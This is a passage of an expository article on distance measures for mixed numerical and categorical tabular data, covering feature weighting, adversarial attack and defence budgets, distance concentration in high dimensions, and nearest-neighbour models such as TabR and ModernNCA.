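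Suppose a numerical feature is spread evenly over its range, which we rescale to run from 0 to 1. A record at u is on average (u² + (1 − u)²)/2 away from the others, and averaging this over all u gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{u^2+(1-u)^2}{2}\,du=\frac{1}{3}$$

For q equally common categories, two random records differ with probability (q − 1)/q, which is 0.8 for five employment types and 0.95 for 20 email providers. If the lender's features were all evenly spread, these two nominal features would contribute 0.80 and 0.95 on average, and the other two would contribute 0.33 each. The nominal features would then make up 72% of the average distance between customers.

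Real numerical features usually contribute less than a third. van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated several distributions and measured the average difference between two records after each kind of scaling. These are their results for 500 records:

| Shape of the feature | Min-max | Standardized | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
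| Normal | 0.19 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| Strongly skewed | 0.09 | 0.77 | 1.49 |
| Two peaks at the extremes | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.50 |

Under min-max scaling, a strongly skewed income would contribute 0.09, less than a tenth of what the 20 email providers contribute. Robust scaling does the opposite, giving the skewed feature three times the influence of the two-peaked one. Standardization is the most even of the three but still underweights skewed features. Under min-max scaling, a feature's contribution to Gower's distance can also shrink just because the lender collects more data. With only 50 records, the normal feature averages 0.25, because a small sample rarely includes extreme values.

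One remedy is to weight numerical and categorical features differently. K-prototypes, a clustering method from 1998, sums the squared numerical differences and adds a penalty γ, chosen by the analyst, for each categorical mismatch. For the lender's min-max scaled records, B is nearer to A than C is only if γ is below 0.486, so the analyst's choice of γ determines which record is nearer. *A Bayesian Finite Mixture Model Approach for Mixed-type Data Clustering* (2026) lists the difficulty of setting such weights as one weakness of these methods. Later methods learn a common space for both types of feature, but *GRACE* (2026) argues that they can't recover similarities that aren't reflected in the dataset.

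### Giving every feature the same average influence

van de Velden and colleagues derive weights from two conditions. The distance between two records must be a sum of one distance per feature, which they call multivariate additivity. This rules out the l2 norm, because its square root makes each feature's contribution depend on the others. They also require commensurability, meaning that the average distance between two records is the same on every feature.

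The construction starts with any distance for each feature, such as the absolute difference for numbers and simple matching for categories. The analyst then divides each one by its own average over pairs of records, and adds up the results. For a nominal feature under simple matching, the average is the probability that two random records differ:

$$m = 1-\sum_a p_a^2$$

where p_a is the share of records in category a. A mismatch then contributes 1/m.

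Suppose two random customers of the lender differ on average by 17 years and 34,000 dollars, and use different email providers 80% of the time. Dividing each difference by its average gives a distance of 1/17 + 2/34 + 1/0.8 = 1.37 from A to B, and 35/17 + 100/34 = 5.00 from A to C. B is much nearer to A, which agrees with most people's judgement.

Van de Velden and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 500 records from a hidden two-dimensional layout. Each record had six numerical features, four of which they cut into 2, 3, 5 and 9 categories. They then removed one feature at a time and recorded how much the distances changed. Under the unbiased distance with simple matching, each feature accounted for exactly one sixth of the total change. Gower's distance and l2 distance on fully standardized one-hot data both gave categorical features too much influence. A scaling factor that Hennig and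 Liao proposed in 2013 to correct this overcorrected, favouring numerical features.

A second simulation tested whether the distances could recover the hidden layout. Three features stayed numerical, and the other three were categorical, all with the same number of categories. With two categories per feature, all the distances performed similarly. With more categories, a version of the unbiased distance that also uses associations between features performed best. Gower's distance did worse when the layout depended more on the numerical features. The researchers also tried the distances on 408 footballers from the Dutch league, described by seven categorical and seven numerical features, and found the same biases. Nobody knows the true distances between footballers, so this test can't show which distance is right.

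The simulations somewhat favour equal weighting because every feature carried information about the hidden layout. If the lender adds eight features unrelated to credit, such as the customer's web browser, its four original features will contribute only a third of the average distance. Wang and colleagues therefore select the important features before measuring distances. They developed their method to find types of sepsis in hospital records, where some measurements matter more clinically than others. Van de Velden and colleagues agree that analysts should use knowledge of which features matter when they have it, and do not claim that their own distance is optimal. They add that when there is no outcome to predict, analysts often have no objective way to know in advance which features matter.

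Giving features equal influence on average also causes a problem when a feature is almost constant, because it must then have a very large influence on the few pairs of records that differ on it. Suppose 1% of customers have been bankrupt. Two random customers differ on this feature with probability 0.0198, so a mismatch contributes 1/0.0198, or about 50. This is about ten times the whole difference between A and C.

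### Choosing weights for an attack

Dividing a feature by 15 is the same as leaving it alone and multiplying its changes by 1/15, so every scaling method already produces a weighted norm. Some researchers have instead chosen the weights to suit a purpose. Their balls have the general form

$$\{\delta : \|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

where δ is the change to the record and Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, each feature gets its own weight, and the l2 ball becomes an ellipsoid whose axes run along the features. Other entries in Ω tilt the ellipsoid.

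LowProFool, the attack that Ballet, Renard and colleagues proposed in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, uses a diagonal matrix. Ballet and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who enters false information and wants it to get past a human expert. The expert will check income carefully but probably not the number of pets, so the attacker should change the pets. The weight of each feature is the absolute value of its correlation with the outcome, and the attack minimizes

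$$\mathcal{L}(x+r,\,t)+\lambda\,\|v\odot r\|_2$$

Here r is the change, t is the outcome the attacker wants, v is the list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first term pushes the model's output towards t, and the second penalizes changes to features that the expert is likely to check. The attack follows the gradient for a fixed number of steps, clips each feature to its observed range, and returns the successful record with the smallest weighted change.

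Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on neural networks for four credit datasets, with 250 test records each. They compared it with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest unweighted change.

| Dataset | Success rate, LowProFool / DeepFool | Plain l2 change | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% / 100% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
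| Australian Credit | 97% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% / 100% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool made larger changes overall than DeepFool but put them in less important features. This shows that the optimization works, but it's weak evidence that the changes are hard to notice, because LowProFool minimizes the weighted change and DeepFool doesn't. In weighted distance, the altered Australian Credit records were also about four times as far from their originals as the nearest real records were.

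Independent evidence is less favourable to LowProFool. He et al. compared it with DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which also minimize the size of the change instead of working within a fixed budget. They rated LowProFool the least imperceptible of the three and found that it made larger changes to features whose values normally vary little. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) points out that nobody had checked LowProFool's definition of imperceptibility, or several alternatives, against human judgement.

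### Choosing weights for a defence

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) uses weighted balls for adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the training records and fits the model to the altered versions. Like LowProFool, it derives the weights from each feature's correlation with the outcome, but it gives strongly correlated features smaller weights instead of larger ones. Suppose income has a correlation of 0.4 with repayment and the number of pets has a correlation of 0.05. LowProFool penalizes a change in income eight times as much as an equal change in the number of pets. Erdemir and colleagues set each weight in proportion to 1 minus the correlation, or 0.60 and 0.95 here, which lets income move 1.6 times as far as the number of pets.

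Ballet and colleagues want to avoid changing features that an expert checks, while Erdemir and colleagues want the model to withstand changes in the features that affect its output most. The right weights therefore depend on what the ball is for, even when two groups use the same correlations.

The tilted ellipsoids use the Mahalanobis distance, which divides out the spread of the features and the correlations between them:

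$$\sqrt{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Analysts also use the Mahalanobis distance to find outliers. In the German Credit data, loan amount and duration have a correlation of 0.62. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.11, while raising one and lowering the other gives 2.29. The l2 norm on standardized features gives 1.41 in both cases. The ellipsoid therefore allows larger changes when they follow the usual pattern, in which larger loans run for longer.

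Erdemir and colleagues adjusted the budgets so that uniform and non-uniform training made changes of about the same average l2 size. They then measured how many of other researchers' attacks each model caught. The table compares uniform balls with ellipsoids based on the covariance of the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. The ranges cover the different sizes of change used in training.

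| Task | Standard training | Uniform balls | Gain from ellipsoids, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 73% | 83% to 90% | 0.5 to 2.7 |
| PDF malware | 11% | 87% | 5.5 |
| Credit risk | 60% | 61% to 71% | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| Twitter spam | 18% | 34% to 90% | −0.5 to 9.6 |

The gains are fairly consistent but mostly small. The credit test used 155 LowProFool attacks, so the largest gain there amounts to about four attacks. The credit models' ordinary accuracy was between 64% and 70%, in a dataset where 70% of applicants are good risks. For Windows malware, the simplest weighting worked best. It allowed training changes only in the features that the attacks could alter, and it gained 2.6 to 7.4 points over uniform balls, more than weighting by correlations did.

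In the spam task, ellipsoid training surprisingly also helped against attacks that stay within a uniform ball. The two kinds of training were matched on the average size of the changes, so some changes in ellipsoid training could exceed the uniform limit. Erdemir and colleagues also trained a model on changes that satisfied both limits. In one comparison, the uniform model caught 31% of attacks, the model with both limits 48%, and the ellipsoid model 62%. The ellipsoid model's advantage therefore seems to come partly from the shape of the ball and partly from training on changes that a strict uniform limit would exclude.

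### What reweighting cannot repair

The published tests provide little evidence about nominal features. Erdemir and colleagues followed Ballet and colleagues in dropping them from the credit data, which left 12 of the 20 features in German Credit. LowProFool's weights are based on each feature's correlation with the outcome, which can't be calculated for a nominal feature until someone assigns numbers to its categories.

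Weighting the one-hot columns gets around this, but it can't produce every pattern of distances. If the column for category a has weight w_a, the weighted l1 distance between categories a and b is w_a + w_b. Suppose the lender wants salaried and self-employed customers to be 0.2 apart, students and unemployed customers to be 0.2 apart, and the two groups to be far from each other. The distances always satisfy

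$$d(\text{salaried},\text{student})+d(\text{self-employed},\text{unemployed})=d(\text{salaried},\text{self-employed})+d(\text{student},\text{unemployed})$$

because each side is the sum of the same four weights. The right side is 0.4, so the two distances on the left average only 0.2. A matrix with off-diagonal entries can separate the groups, but then somebody has to decide how far apart they should be.

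Weights also don't remove impossible records from a ball. If the weights are finite, an ellipsoid extends in every direction, so it still contains records with fractional values for email provider and records whose debts don't add up to the stated total. For an exact linear rule like the one about debt, an analyst can flatten the ellipsoid until every record in it obeys the rule. This doesn't work for a rule such as "customers with no mortgage have no mortgage payments", because that rule applies only to some records. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports that, apart from the work of Simonetto and colleagues, existing attacks on tabular models didn't support relationships between features.

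A weighted norm gives a change and its reverse the same size, and that size doesn't depend on the starting value. Raising a stated income by 20,000 dollars counts as much as lowering it by 20,000, although only the increase is likely to help a loan applicant. The increase also counts the same for someone earning 20,000 dollars, whose income would double, as for someone earning 180,000. Taking the logarithm of income would make the increase larger for the lower earner, but a change and its reverse would still have the same size. A lender who wants those sizes to differ has to use a function that is neither a norm nor a metric, since both are symmetric.

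## How distances behave in many dimensions

Most of the distances discussed so far add up one contribution per feature. When a table has many features, large and small contributions tend to average out, so the totals are similar for every pair of records. As a result, the relative gap between the nearest and farthest records shrinks as the number of features grows, which is called distance concentration. It differs from concentration of measure, which concerns how close most points lie to a large set and matters for proofs about robustness.

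### The theorem and its converse

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a condition under which the gap vanishes. Suppose we draw n stored points and a query point independently, and let D be the distance from the query to a random stored point when the data has m dimensions. If, for some constant p > 0,

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D^p)}{\left(E[D^p]\right)^2}=0$$

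then for every ε > 0

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}P\left[D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\right]=1$$

where D_max and D_min are the distances to the farthest and nearest stored points. The proof is short. Dividing D^p by its mean gives a quantity with mean 1 and a variance that shrinks to zero, so it is almost certainly close to 1. The number of stored points stays fixed, so all n of these quantities are close to 1 together, including the smallest and the largest. Nothing in this argument requires numerical features, so it applies to Hamming distance too.

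The condition holds for independent and identically distributed features and for some dependent ones. Beyer and colleagues tried a case in which each feature depends on the previous one and varies more, and distances concentrated almost as they do for independent uniform features. In their simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about 10 million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, roughly ten times as far in 10 dimensions, and four times as far in 20.

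Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved a converse. If the gap vanishes, the relative variance (the ratio in the condition) must vanish too, provided the sample is large enough for the average distance to lie between the smallest and the largest. So if the relative variance stays above zero, the gap between the nearest and farthest distances doesn't vanish. Strictly, this also requires a limit on how common extremely large distances are, because even rare ones can keep the variance high while a sample of fixed size shows almost no gap. The Hamming distance can't exceed the number of features, so it meets this requirement whenever the average distance grows in proportion to that number.

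### Hamming distances between random records

Take m independent nominal features, each with four equally common categories. Two random records differ on any one feature with probability 3/4. Their Hamming distance therefore has mean 0.75m and variance m × 0.75 × 0.25, which gives

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}=\frac{\sqrt{0.1875\,m}}{0.75\,m}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{3m}}$$

The table shows what this means for a search among 1,000 stored records. The nearest and farthest distances are medians over many such searches.

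| Features | Mean distance | Standard deviation / mean | Nearest | Farthest | Searches with a tie for nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 18% | 3 | 10 | 62% |
| 30 | 22.5 | 11% | 14 | 29 | 43% |
| 100 | 75 | 5.8% | 61 | 88 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 1.8% | 705 | 793 | 11% |

With 1,000 features, the farthest record is only 12% farther away than the nearest. A ball of radius 700 would probably contain none of the stored records, and one of radius 800 all of them. This narrow range of distances matters less for robustness tests, because an attacker who can change two or three features stays far closer to the original record than any stored record is.

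Hamming distances are whole numbers, so many records tie. With 10 features, about 280 of the 1,000 records are at distance 8. When several records tie for nearest, the software has to break the tie, perhaps by their order in the file, so sorting the table differently could change a prediction. Adding features makes ties rarer, even though the relative gap shrinks, because the absolute standard deviation grows and the distances cover more whole numbers. Ties are therefore more of a problem when a table has few nominal features, and concentration when it has many.

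The l-infinity norm produces the most extreme ties. Alonso (2015), in *A Hausdorff Dimension for Finite Sets*, calls a point "focal" if its distance to every other point equals the largest distance in the set. A focal point has no meaningful nearest neighbour. In a one-hot encoded nominal table, every record is focal because all distinct records are at l-infinity distance 1. Alonso also shows that comparing the shortest and longest distances in a dataset can miss this problem. In one example, two of eight points are very close together while each of the other six is focal.

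With q equally common categories per feature, the ratio of standard deviation to mean becomes 1/√((q − 1)m). Distances are therefore more alike relative to their mean when features have more categories, because nearly every pair of records then differs on nearly every feature. Unequal category frequencies have the opposite effect. In a table of 100 independent yes/no flags that each apply to 1% of customers, the mean distance is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 70% of the mean.

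This agrees with *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012), which found more contrast in data where most entries are zero. The paper measured contrast as the average distance divided by the distance to the nearest neighbour. But 37% of the customers in this example have no flags, so they are all at distance 0 from each other and can't be separated, even though the distances are well spread overall.

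### Columns, features and correlations

A nominal feature with 1,000 categories adds 1,000 one-hot columns, but each record has only one of those categories. The feature adds at most 1 to the Hamming distance between two records. Counting columns therefore overstates the table's effective, or intrinsic, dimension.

Relative variance can be misleading here too, because tables with the same relative variance can give very different search results. By the formula above, one feature with 1,000 equally common categories gives a standard deviation of 3.2% of the mean, exactly the same as 999 independent yes/no features. The single feature splits 100,000 stored records sharply into about 100 that match the query, at distance 0, and the rest, at distance 1. With the 999 yes/no features, distances range from about 430 to about 570, with no such split.

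He, Kumar and Chang estimated effective dimension by counting the principal components (uncorrelated combinations of columns) needed to retain 85% of the data's variance. This gave 22 for a set of image colour histograms with 1,382 columns and 71 for a set of image features with 10,000 columns. The method can fail badly on one-hot columns. A single feature with 1,000 equally common categories spreads its variance evenly over 999 directions, so the 85% rule would count about 850 dimensions for that one feature.

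Correlated features slow concentration down and can stop it. Suppose that, for every pair of features, the mismatches between two random records have correlation ρ. The variance of the Hamming distance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=m\,p(1-p)\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

where p is the probability of a mismatch on one feature. With four categories and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 19% of the mean for 100 features and 18% for 1,000. It never falls below the value for 10 independent features, however many more someone adds. For evenly split yes/no features, the correlation between mismatches is the square of the correlation between the features themselves, so ρ = 0.1 requires correlations of about 0.32.

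These correlations prevent concentration only if they are widespread. If each feature is related to only a few others, the bracket stays bounded and the distances still concentrate. Durrant and Kabán use this to explain why distances concentrated in the dependent cases that Beyer and colleagues tried.

Durrant and Kabán then studied data in which a few hidden factors influence the features and each feature has its own independent noise. In a lender's data, for example, a customer's wealth might affect income, savings and loan size. They found that l2 distances generally don't concentrate if the number of features that depend on the factors grows in proportion to the total number of features, but that adding many features that contain only noise makes them concentrate.

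Their comparison of real datasets supports the same conclusion. In an adenocarcinoma dataset with 9,857 gene measurements, half of the other records were within 1.3 times the distance to the nearest neighbour, whichever record was the starting point. Distances were much more spread out in a collection of research papers with 13,649 word features. However, the gene dataset has 25 records and the collection has 1,740 papers. A larger sample usually contains a closer nearest neighbour, so sample size could explain part of the difference.

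### Hubs

Even when distances are nearly equal, some points can be slightly closer than average to almost all the others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (*Hubs in Space*, 2010) studied how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average is always k, but in many dimensions a few points, called hubs, appear very often, while others appear rarely or never.

Radovanović and colleagues measured this by skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few values are far above the rest. For 10,000 random points and k = 5, these were the results with l2 distance:

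| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

*Hubs in Space* also covers 50 real datasets, across which the number of dimensions and the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62. The later *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces* (2018) derives a formula for how many lists a given point appears on.

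In a nominal table, hubs can arise because some categories are more common than others. Suppose a table has 100 independent yes/no features, each with 30% yes answers. A record with 30 yes answers is at an average distance of 42 from the others, and a record with 20 is at an average distance of 38. The difference is almost one standard deviation, so the record with 20 yes answers will appear on many more nearest-neighbour lists. A customer with the most common value of nearly every feature could become a neighbour of a large share of the lender's customers, and an error in that customer's label would affect many predictions.

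If all categories are equally common and the features are independent, every possible record has the same distribution of distances to the others, so no record is more central than the rest. Some records appear on more nearest-neighbor lists than others, but only by chance. In the example with four equally common categories, distances are strongly concentrated, but there are no systematic hubs.

### Fractional norms

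One proposed remedy is to change the norm. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, analysed the relative contrast, (D_max − D_min)/D_min, for points with independent uniform coordinates. For two points in d dimensions, with distances measured from the origin, they found that for large d

$$E\left[\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}\right]\approx\frac{C}{\sqrt{d}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2p+1}}$$

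where C is a constant and p is the exponent of the norm. A smaller exponent gives more contrast, so they prefer l1 to l2 and suggest going below 1, to what they call fractional distances. In simulations with ten points, l1 gave more contrast than l2 in 85% of trials in two dimensions and in 98% of trials in 100 dimensions.

The contrast still falls as 1/√d for every exponent p. Moving from p = 2 to p = 0.5 multiplies it by 1.58, the same gain as cutting the number of features from 50 to 20. Fractional distances also violate the triangle inequality. With p = 0.5, the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 4, but the two steps through (1, 0) add up to 2. Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs still appear with p = 0.5.

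François, Wertz and Verleysen (2007), in *The concentration of fractional distances*, defended the use of alternative distances but showed that fractional ones aren't always less concentrated than l2. For example, suppose the difference between two records on each feature is usually 1 but is 10 in 1% of cases, independently across features. For a large number of features m, the standard deviation of the l2 distance is about 2.5/√m times its mean, while for the distance with p = 0.5 it is about 0.4/√m times the mean. The smaller exponent shrinks the rare large differences, which provide most of the spread in the l2 distance. A table with strongly skewed features such as income could behave like this.

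In a one-hot encoded nominal table, fractional norms give the same neighbours as l1 and l2, because the distance between records that differ on h features is (2h)^(1/p), which increases with h for every p. But a smaller p increases the contrast between the farthest and nearest records. In the search with 100 features, the farthest record is 1.44 times as far away as the nearest under l1 and 2.08 times as far under p = 0.5. Higher contrast therefore isn't evidence that a distance finds better neighbours.

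### Finding the right neighbours anyway

Beyer and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour search can still work well in many dimensions if the data falls into clusters and the query belongs to one of them. Suppose two records differ on each feature with probability 1/2 if they belong to the same group, and with probability 3/4 otherwise. With 10 independent features, the average distances are 5 and 7.5, and a record from the query's own group is farther away than one from another group in about 8% of comparisons. With 100 features, the averages are 50 and 75, with standard deviations of 5 and 4.3, so this almost never happens. The concentration of distances within each group makes the groups easier to tell apart, but which member of the query's group is nearest is still largely a matter of chance.

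In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) assume that the recorded data is the truth plus random noise, and they call distances meaningful if the recorded neighbours are the true ones. Let x be a query, y its true neighbour and z a point farther away. Whether noise hides the true neighbour depends on how quickly the true gap in squared distances, ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖², grows with the number of dimensions d. If each dimension's contribution is bounded and the gap grows faster than √d, the probability that y is still nearer to x than z is in the recorded data tends to 1. If the gap grows more slowly than √d, that probability tends to 1/2.

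This is because the noise adds a large amount to both squared distances, but most of it is the same for y and z. Only the random fluctuation in the noise can change their order, and this fluctuation grows as √d. For example, let y equal x, let z differ from x by 0.5 in every dimension, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. The typical recorded distance to z is then only 6% larger than the distance to y, however many dimensions there are. But according to the formula that Vandaele and colleagues derive, the chance of ranking the two correctly is about 58% for 10 dimensions, 75% for 100 and 98% for 1,000. If the gap between the squared distances grows only as d^(3/4), the relative difference shrinks to zero as d increases, but the ranking still becomes reliable.

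This is a good reason not to treat low contrast as proof that a search has failed. The result assumes continuous noise with the same distribution in every dimension, so it doesn't cover categorical errors, such as a clerk entering the wrong employment type. Similar reasoning should work for independent coding errors, because the number of mismatches they cause also fluctuates by about √m. It wouldn't work for errors that affect many features at once, such as merging two customers' files.

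In *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, Ting and Zhu (2021) claim that their similarity measure avoids concentration altogether. The method picks ψ stored records at random and assigns every point to the closest of them, which divides the space into ψ cells. It repeats this t times and codes each record as a list of the cells it falls into. The similarity of two records is the share of repetitions in which they fall into the same cell. Ting and Zhu report that the measure performs consistently well in search, clustering and classification, whether there are few dimensions or many, while l2 distance gives mixed results.

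Ting and Zhu's theoretical case is weaker. Their theorem bounds the probability that two random points have identical codes at 1/ψ^t, whatever the number of dimensions. This bound can't be right in general, because cells differ in size and two random points are more likely to share a large one. With ψ = 2, t = 1 and points spread evenly along a line, the probability is 7/12, which is more than 1/2. Identical codes may still be rare when t is large, but different codes don't show that a search can find the right neighbour. Plain Hamming distance also distinguishes any two different records, and Ting and Zhu call their definition of distinguishability "rather weak". The cells also depend on an ordinary distance, so someone still has to choose the encoding and scaling.

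### Tables with tens of features

The theorems describe what happens as the number of features goes to infinity, but many tables have fewer than 50. With 30 independent four-category features, the farthest of 1,000 records is still about twice as far as the nearest. Real features are usually correlated, which tends to preserve more contrast between near and far records. Radovanović and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of many standard datasets with mostly numerical features, and measured the skewness of their neighbour counts for k = 10.

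| Dataset | Features | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 5.4 | 0.28 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 6.0 | 0.56 |
| Parkinson's disease | 22 | 4.4 | 0.73 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 13.6 | 1.72 |
| Spam email | 57 | 11.5 | 1.92 |
| Heart arrhythmia | 279 | 21.6 | 1.98 |

In every row, the intrinsic dimension is lower than the number of features, and in the larger tables it is much lower. Concentration is therefore probably a minor problem for a typical table with 10 or 20 features. Hubs are already noticeable at 34 and 57 features, where the skewness is similar to that of random data with 20 independent dimensions. Tables with hundreds of weakly related features, such as those describing software files, are at greater risk.

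For the lender's four features, the choice of scaling matters far more than concentration. Concentration would matter if the lender bought several hundred extra features about its customers, most of them unrelated to credit. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the distance to the nearest neighbour with the average distance for a sample of typical queries. If the two are close, the lender should check whether the neighbours are still informative, for example by testing whether they predict repayment for held-out customers.

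## Nearest-neighbour methods on mixed tables

An analyst can fit the distance to the data instead of choosing an encoding, a scale and a weight for every feature by hand. This has made nearest-neighbour methods competitive again for prediction. People also look for the closest record to explain a decision or to check whether synthetic data exposes real people, but they usually use fixed distances for these tasks.

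### Learning the space in which neighbours are close

Plain k-nearest neighbours does badly on most tables. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2023), in *TabR*, compared ten models on up to 11 datasets. Plain k-nearest neighbours had an average rank of 6.0, against 3.7 for an ordinary neural network. Their own model, TabR, had an average rank of 1.3. It puts a neighbour search inside a neural network:

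1. The network turns the new record and every training record into vectors, called keys.
2. It finds the 96 training records whose keys are closest to the new record's key in l2 distance.
3. It gives each of these neighbours a weight that falls as the squared distance grows.
4. Each neighbour contributes its label plus a correction, which the network computes from the difference between the two keys. If a neighbouring house sold for 300,000 dollars but is smaller, for example, the correction can raise that figure.
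5. The network adds the weighted contributions to its own description of the new record and makes a prediction.

Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the prediction error. In the simplest version, TabR-S, the layers before the search are linear, so the distance between two records is

$$d(x,x')=\|M(x-x')\|_2$$

where M is a learned matrix and x contains the scaled numbers and one-hot columns. This is the same form as the tilted ellipsoids used in adversarial training, except that prediction error determines the matrix. Each category a has its own column m_a in M, and two categories are ‖m_a − m_b‖ apart. Training therefore sets the distance between two email providers and the exchange rate between providers and years of age at the same time.

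The form of the distance mattered a lot. Gorishniy and colleagues began with standard attention, which scores a pair of records by multiplying two differently transformed versions of them, and it did no better than the ordinary network. Using one transformation for both records and measuring l2 distance cut the error on California house prices from 0.489 to 0.418. These are results for single models:

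| Dataset | Plain k-nearest neighbours | Ordinary network | TabR |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.588 | 0.499 | 0.400 |
| Weather (error) | 2.296 | 1.905 | 1.690 |
| Adult, income class (accuracy) | 83.4% | 85.3% | 87.0% |
| Forest cover type (accuracy) | 92.7% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| Microsoft search ranking (error) | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.750 |

Boosted trees are the usual standard for tables. They add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Gorishniy and colleagues compared TabR with boosted trees on 43 tasks from a benchmark that other researchers had built to show that trees outperform neural networks. Groups of TabR models beat groups of XGBoost models, a popular kind of boosted tree, on 26 tasks, tied on 14 and lost on 3. Against CatBoost, another kind, they won on 23, tied on 13 and lost on 7. TabR is slower to train, however,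 taking an hour and 46 minutes on the Microsoft data, compared with under four minutes for XGBoost.

Gorishniy and colleagues also gave XGBoost the average features and labels of each record's 96 nearest neighbours in the original, unlearned space. This brought no noticeable improvement.

### Predicting from distances alone

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, made the distance do even more of the work. Their model, ModernNCA, updates a method from 2004 called neighbourhood components analysis. A network φ maps each record to a point, and the prediction is a weighted average of the training labels:

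$$\hat y(x)=\sum_i \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}\,y_i,\qquad d_i=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\|_2$$

An ordinary neighbour search depends only on the ranking of distances, but ModernNCA also depends on their size. Suppose three stored customers are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a new one, and only the nearest repaid. Their weights in ModernNCA are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted probability of default is 0.33. Doubling every distance changes the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the prediction falls to 0.13.

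Computing distances to every training record is slow, so during training ModernNCA compares each batch with a random sample of the records. Sampling 30% to 50% of the records gave better predictions than using all of them. Ye and colleagues suggest that the changing samples make the map less sensitive to noisy neighbours.

On 300 datasets, ModernNCA did significantly better than plain k-nearest neighbours on 79% and worse on 14%. It did better than CatBoost on 38% and worse on 35%, and better than TabR on 41% and worse on 23%. Much of the improvement over the 2004 method didn't require a deep network. On 27 classification datasets, a linear map with better training and weighted voting matched an ordinary neural network.

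Later comparisons are less favourable to ModernNCA. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including ModernNCA, on 51 hand-selected datasets. When several tuned versions of each model were combined, the top four were the neural networks TabM and RealMLP and the boosted-tree methods LightGBM and CatBoost. The choice of datasets may explain part of the difference, since only 39 of the 300 datasets in the collection that Ye and colleagues used met TabArena's criteria.

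Since then, tabular foundation models have taken the lead. They train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, and then predict new rows in a table using its labelled rows, without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that its model outperforms earlier methods, including ModernNCA, on TabArena datasets with up to 10,000 rows. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, report that the strongest foundation models now rank well ahead of tuned boosted trees and deep tabular networks. Both reports come from developers of such models, although the benchmark is public.

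Some foundation models still search for neighbours, such as TabPFN-kNN, which adds an explicit search when it makes predictions (*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, 2026). *TabDPT-Turbo* (2026) drops the search to save time, on the grounds that attention over a long list of rows already favours nearby ones. So the best current models may still use something like nearest neighbours, even though nobody chose the distance.

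### Random-forest proximities

An older way to learn a distance needs no common scale. It uses a random forest, a method Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 that grows many decision trees, each on a random sample of the data. Each tree applies a series of tests to a record and assigns it to a final group, or leaf. The proximity of two records is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf, and 1 minus the proximity serves as a distance.

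Take a forest of only four trees, each with one question, and the lender's records A, B and C:

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is income below $70,000? | yes | yes | no |
| Is the customer younger than 60? | yes | yes | no |
| Is the customer salaried or self-employed? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the email provider P or S? | yes | no | yes |

A and B fall into different groups in one of the four trees, so the distance between them is 0.25. A and C fall into different groups in two trees, so their distance is 0.5. Measuring income in euros or taking its logarithm would change the threshold in a tree's question about income, but not the resulting groups. The method doesn't require converting years into dollars or assigning numbers to email providers, although some software requires numeric codes for categories, which limits how its trees can group them.

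The distance obeys the triangle inequality. If x and z are in different leaves of a tree, y can't share a leaf with both, so the inequality holds for each tree and therefore for the average. But different records can be at distance 0, because a tree doesn't separate records within a leaf. All records that never share a leaf with A are at distance 1 from it, so the forest can't rank them. Deeper trees have smaller leaves and put more pairs at distance 1.

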